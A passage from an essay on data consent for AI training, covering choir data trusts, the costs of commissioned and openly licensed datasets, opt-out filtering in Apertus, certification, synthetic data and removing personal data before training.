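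Before settling the terms, the team surveyed the singers. Only 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with people outside the project training one. An ordinary opt-out would have recorded the same answer for both uses. The singers also thought of themselves as groups, with 92% wanting credit for their choir and 34% wanting it for themselves.

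### Who speaks for the group, and what happens to dissenters?

The choirs' views on licensing came from an online vote by 37 people. About 90% agreed that the intermediary should share the recordings with users who follow the licence, and about 80% favoured non-commercial sharing with credit to the choirs. Ding and colleagues concluded that a non-commercial Creative Commons licence would suit the group. But the project involved hundreds of singers, and the 90% represents only about 33 people. The voters also split into three groups, one of which welcomed wide reuse while the other two opposed public sharing and commercial use. The vote is useful evidence about the options, but it gives weak grounds for deciding on everyone's behalf.

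The intermediary's independence matters too. Serpentine put on the exhibition that needed the recordings, and its company now decides who else may use them. Those interests may coincide, but a singer who thought the exhibition had misused a recording would have to complain to the institution that staged it. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, the project's web page, lists participatory decision-making among the project's challenges. Such problems are more serious for a people than for a choir, because members may live far apart, recognise different leaders, and be unable to leave as a singer can leave a choir.

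A choir also shows why dissent is difficult. The soloists sang into their own microphones, so an engineer could leave one out fairly easily. The other singers' voices blend in the recordings of the room, so removing one would probably mean discarding the whole performance. Letting one singer veto a use deprives the rest of something they wanted to share, while letting the majority decide can give a singer's voice to a company that singer would have refused.

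The best compromise is to let the group narrow what each member has agreed to, but never widen it. A choir could then forbid commercial use even if some members would allow it, and nobody's voice would be used to train a model they had rejected. This would be expensive, since choirs might have to record again without the members who opposed outside use. One hard case is a Māori speaker who wants to sell recordings of her own everyday speech to a technology company against her community's wishes. The community has a stake in the language, but the voice is hers, so vetoing the sale would need a stronger justification than vetoing the use of a ceremonial song.

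### Why control of the data does not give control of the model

Perry and colleagues distinguish three things a community might control: where its work is stored, the terms on which it circulates, and what happens when a model learns from it. They find that artists' groups have made real progress on storage and circulation, but that their control over learning is mostly limited to consenting to training. The choirs agreed to the training, but they do not decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition.

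The same gap appears in the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that artists formed when their gallery closed in 2023. Each studio keeps its own archive, and the members vote every quarter on how to look after it. They can withdraw a work from the archive but have no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model trained on it.

People can even keep their data on their own devices and still have no say over what a model trained on it is for. Google trains its phone keyboard, Gboard, with a method called federated learning. Each phone uses what its owner types to calculate a small adjustment to the model and sends Google only the adjustment. Google combines the adjustments from many phones into one model, which it controls.

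A community can close some of this gap by setting terms for the model in the contract before it hands over the data. The choirs could require a developer to ask again before adapting or selling the model, and to retire it on an agreed date. They can insist on this as long as developers cannot get the recordings elsewhere. The patients whose photographs LAION-5B links to have no such bargaining power, because they do not know one another, most of them probably do not know that they are in the dataset, and developers could download their pictures without asking. Collective control would now come too late to protect them, so that responsibility falls to the curators, distributors and developers who already have the links or the pictures.

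## Can large models be trained on responsibly curated data?

Developers often defend scraping by arguing that asking everyone would cost too much. *GeoDE*, a small dataset, gives a rough idea of the price. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a vendor to pay more than 4,500 people around the world to photograph everyday objects such as stoves and dustbins. The contributors gave explicit permission for machine learning. The 61,940 images cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in all. At that rate, CommonPool's 12.8 billion images would cost about $13.8 billion.

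Pictures of people would cost more. The GeoDE figure leaves out the researchers' own time, and because the team avoided identifiable people, it did not have to explain the risk of deepfakes, collect signatures from everyone pictured or handle withdrawals for years afterwards. Sony did all this for FHIBE, which cost roughly $74 an image. At that rate, a dataset the size of CommonPool would cost more than $900 billion.

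A developer does not need all 12.8 billion pictures in CommonPool. A model trained on the best subset its curators found, 1.4 billion image-text pairs, did better than one trained on the whole pool. At GeoDE's price per picture, commissioning 1.4 billion pictures would cost about $1.5 billion. Pictures taken for a purpose can also be more useful individually. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple model to recognise 13 kinds of object from 250 GeoDE pictures. Training on all 4,788 relevant pictures from DollarStreet, an earlier collection by photographers, gave lower accuracy on other GeoDE pictures. When they tested on DollarStreet pictures instead, training on 3,000 GeoDE pictures matched training on 250 from DollarStreet. Recognising 13 household objects is far easier than drawing whatever a user asks for, so these results don't show how many commissioned pictures an image generator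 would need.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. It assumes a writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Ruth would earn 43 cents for her 200-word post about her brother's drinking, and a novelist would earn $150 for a book. Even at that wage, the text would cost at least ten times as much as training the model in every case, and 300 times as much for GPT-4. For three of the ten companies examined, the cost would exceed a year's revenue.

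Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low rates, but they estimated the cost of writing new text, and a developer only needs permission to use existing text. Ruth, who wrote her post to get advice, might let a developer use it for free or refuse at any price. Permission can also cost far more than having the text written, since Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to about $3,000 a book.

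### Text that its owners have already released

Some copyright owners already let anyone use their work for any purpose. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text that was either licensed this way or in the public domain. It came from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, parliamentary debates and old books. They excluded text under licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions. They also avoided text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed work can be freely licensed.

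Checking the licences was harder than choosing the rule, since people often repost someone else's work under a licence they had no right to grant. The team rejected several sources because it could not be sure that the licence came from the copyright holder. For web pages, it used software to search 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. The software also matched pages where the licence covered only a single picture, so the team checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those that licensed all their content. The team acknowledges that some mislabelled work may remain in the dataset.

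The team then trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens from the collection. Comma beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did well on academic knowledge and very well on code, but worse on two tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that performance on one of these two tests depends on text such as personal blogs and writing about hobbies and sport, and their collection has little of it. Few people attach an open licence to a post about their hobby, so a strict permission rule tends to exclude writing about everyday life.

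The models used as Comma's main comparison were also old. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests. The Common Pile cannot easily supply that much text. To train a second version of Comma on two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times.

Other teams have built similar collections, including *Common Corpus* (2025), *The German Commons* (2025) and KL3M, which consists almost entirely of government documents.

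| Collection | Size | What it admits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | Mostly English text, public domain or licensed for any purpose | Little everyday writing |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 terabytes | Text in many languages under similar terms | No full licence record for every document |
| KL3M | 3 terabytes | Mainly English government records | Little variety |
| German Commons | 154 billion tokens | Openly licensed German text from providers such as libraries and public bodies | Small |

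In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) made the fairest comparison, because they changed only the training data. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each and averaged the scores on 11 tests. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages scraped from the web, scored 57%, compared with 50% for the one trained on the Common Pile's training mixture and 47% for the one trained on the English part of Common Corpus.

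A fourth dataset, *MixtureVitae* (2025), came close to FineWeb-Edu with 56%, but its rule for including material was looser. Besides openly licensed text, it includes material that its makers consider low-risk and a large amount of synthetic text full of mathematics, instructions and reasoning. Two of the 11 tests favour models trained on that kind of material. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 64% to 59%. Nezhurina and colleagues reasonably conclude that licensing status alone does not predict performance, since filtering and the mix of material matter too. However, the two collections with the stricter rules scored below every well-filtered web collection at every model size tested.

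### Scraping the web but honouring refusals

Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, follows a more permissive rule that allows training on a page unless its site has refused. For the first version, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025, *Apertus*) checked which sites now bar AI crawlers and removed those sites from every crawl since 2013. This respects the wishes of owners who objected only after Common Crawl had copied their pages. Enough text remained to train models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

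*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) added pictures and sound in October. The team also reviewed each dataset's licence and excluded material limited to research or non-commercial use. But about two thirds of the text in the main training stages is filtered web text, and Kandpal and colleagues point out that an open licence on a web collection usually covers the collection and not the pages inside it. So although Apertus respects known refusals, nobody has given permission for most of its text.

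The opt-out rule is even weaker for images. The team's database of robots.txt files covered only some of the sites in MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images. Keeping only sites in the database would have removed about 96% of the collection. The team instead removed only known refusals, about 2%, so nearly everything it kept came from sites whose robots.txt files it had not checked. Some other datasets record only the server that hosted each image, and the team noted that it could not apply opt-outs to them at all.

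Apertus 1.5 is roughly level with a good model from 2024 and well behind a newer one on most tests, as these scores for the smaller version show:

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 1.5 8B | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Qwen3.5 9B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 70.5 | 72.4 | 83.7 |
| Following instructions | 87.1 | 75.0 | 84.3 |
| Mathematics | 51.2 | 47.6 | 87.2 |
| Writing code | 68.8 | 65.1 | 88.3 |

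The larger version does less well against its rivals, scoring 76.5% on general knowledge compared with 87.6% for a Llama model of the same size. These models differ in computation and technique as well as data, so the gaps do not measure the effect of honouring refusals.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested whether excluding sites that bar AI crawlers makes a model perform worse, and found differences too small to matter. They removed from FineWeb-Edu every site that barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which reduced the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained one model on the full version and one on the reduced version, each with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on the full version averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the reduced version averaged 42.8%. When the team also removed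 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6%.

This is encouraging, but filtering might do more harm to a bigger model, because both of these models used far less text than was available and neither ran short. Other sites also republish much of what the refusing publishers write. Passages of 50 consecutive words or word pieces from the *New York Times* site appeared in 0.35% of documents before the filtering and 0.27% afterwards. A model can therefore still learn the paper's news, which helps the developer but goes against the newspaper's refusal.

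Fan and colleagues did find a loss in medicine, where large publishers hold much of the best text. A developer could reduce the loss by licensing their text, which would be much cheaper than paying everyone on the web.

### Permission to copy and consent to be included

All these rules concern whoever owns a text or runs a website. If Ruth's forum used an open licence, her account of Owen's relapse would meet the Common Pile's rule. Kandpal and colleagues' software replaces email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, but her post contains none. The collection also includes 40 million pages of American court decisions, which are free of copyright but can describe a named person's divorce, illness or crime.

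Kandpal and colleagues call their work a first step and concede that an author who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind. Others use the word "ethical" more freely. *Common Corpus* is described in its subtitle as the largest collection of ethical data, though its rule for including data is about copyright. Loakman and Lin describe Dolma as ethically collected, although its makers built it from Common Crawl without asking the people in it.

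A few collections have consent from their contributors. Kandpal and Raffel mention Common Voice, for which volunteers read sentences aloud, and WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations with a chatbot. In both cases people made something new, knowing where it would go. To build a web-sized collection this way, curators would have to persuade millions of people to release posts they wrote years ago for other readers. Contributors also cannot consent for other people they mention, such as a friend whose illness comes up in a WildChat conversation.

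Curators can avoid the problem by leaving people out of the pictures, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did. Only 0.78% of the pictures they received contained identifying information. This works for training a model to recognise objects such as stoves, but not for training one to generate scenes with people, such as weddings.

### What a certificate verifies

Fairly Trained, a nonprofit, certifies generative models whose developers had the right to use their training data because they owned it, licensed it or took it from the public domain. In 2024, it certified a language model trained on KL3M. Certification helps customers find responsibly trained models and rewards developers who paid for material or searched for free sources.

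A copyright license does not establish that the people in the data agreed to its use. Lapine's surgeon probably owned the copyright in his photographs of her face. If he had licensed them to an AI company, the company would have had a valid license without her consent.

Perry and colleagues note that a certifier audits a training set after the developer has already used the records. A certificate also gives contributors no say over the model. Bad documentation, such as the Apache-2.0 label on Samir's recordings, can mislead a certifier. Certifiers could trace a random sample of records back to their sources and award a separate mark for the consent of the people recorded.

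### Consortia, paid licences and synthetic data

Institutions can share the cost of clearing data by forming a consortium. For *Common Corpus*, the French Ministry of Culture backed part of the work, Wikimedia organisations helped with the encyclopaedia text, and computing centres stored and processed the files. A consortium needs to check each licence only once, and its members can bargain together, as the singers in the Choral Data Trust can. But a library can share only the rights it holds, and a group of hospitals would still owe each patient confidentiality.

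Paid licensing has grown quickly. Kandpal and Raffel list AI companies' deals with The Atlantic, Reuters, the academic publisher Wiley and Reddit, among others. The money goes to publishers and platforms, and most people who write on the web receive none. Paying Ruth directly would be hard, because few web pages identify their authors in a form that software can read, and the cost of sending her 43 cents would probably exceed the payment. The OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) calls the present arrangements "fragmented and transaction-intensive" and considers licensing, like opt-outs, only a partial remedy.

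The models that write synthetic data were themselves trained on existing text, so using synthetic data does not necessarily avoid the need to ask for consent. *MixtureVitae* relies on synthetic text from "permissive models and sources", but a developer can put a permissive licence on a model trained on scraped pages. If scraping those pages wronged their authors, generating new text with the model does not undo the wrong. One of the curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed also doubted that synthetic data could fill gaps in the original data, because it has "the same underlying data distribution".

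Even the makers of Apertus depend on outside models. In the last stage of training, they trained the smaller version of Apertus 1.5 using criticisms from a Qwen model, whose developer has released its weights but not its training data. Xu and colleagues also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers. With this method, Apertus followed their published principles more closely but lost about 3% on mathematics, so they chose Qwen.

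Synthetic data can still protect privacy. A model could write thousands of invented posts by worried relatives, and a chatbot trained on those would have no direct access to Owen's story. The developer would have to check that the first model had not repeated real posts.

### Removing personal data before training

Developers could also keep scraping but delete personal information before training. Apertus's makers do this for text, as do Kandpal and colleagues. It takes little effort and is worth doing, but a program that searches for phone numbers cannot recognise a story about a schoolteacher who started drinking again as personal information. For pictures and sound, Xu and colleagues mostly rely on whatever filtering the datasets' publishers did, so Anna's face and caption could remain in the data.

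Andrews and colleagues warn that software that maps a person's facial features to hide their face may violate an Illinois law on biometric data, because the law restricts scans of facial geometry even when nobody uses them to identify anyone. A curator told Zhao and colleagues that quality filters discard writing in African-American vernacular because it does not look like standard English. Developers who filter more strictly therefore have to check whose writing they are removing.

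### Would careful developers lose to careless ones?

A company that curates responsibly pays for checks that its rivals skip, and may end up with a worse model. The curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed felt this pressure. One spent two years downloading files by hand because the source did not allow scraping. Another said that funders are hard to convince, and a third doubted that people would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large. If customers choose the most capable model, the company loses business to less careful rivals, who then set the standard for everybody.

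Rules that bind every developer would remove much of this disadvantage. A recital in the EU's AI Act uses the same argument: developers who sell general-purpose models in Europe should respect copyright opt-outs wherever they train, so that nobody gains an advantage from lower standards elsewhere. A company could still ignore opt-outs when training models for other markets, and regulators would have to detect violations from outside. But few large developers would want to give up European customers.

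A rule also has to cover copies already scraped, or the companies that scraped early would keep their advantage. Apertus's developers applied current opt-outs to archives from 2013, so lawmakers could require other developers to do the same.

If every developer had to pay for all its training text, even at Kandpal and Raffel's low rates, only the richest companies could continue, and users would have fewer models to choose from. Requiring developers to honour refusals would be far less of a burden, at least on Fan and colleagues' evidence. So would requiring them to leave out support forums, patient photographs and other sources where exposure could do serious harm. The expense of asking everyone for permission therefore doesn't justify ignoring people who have already refused.
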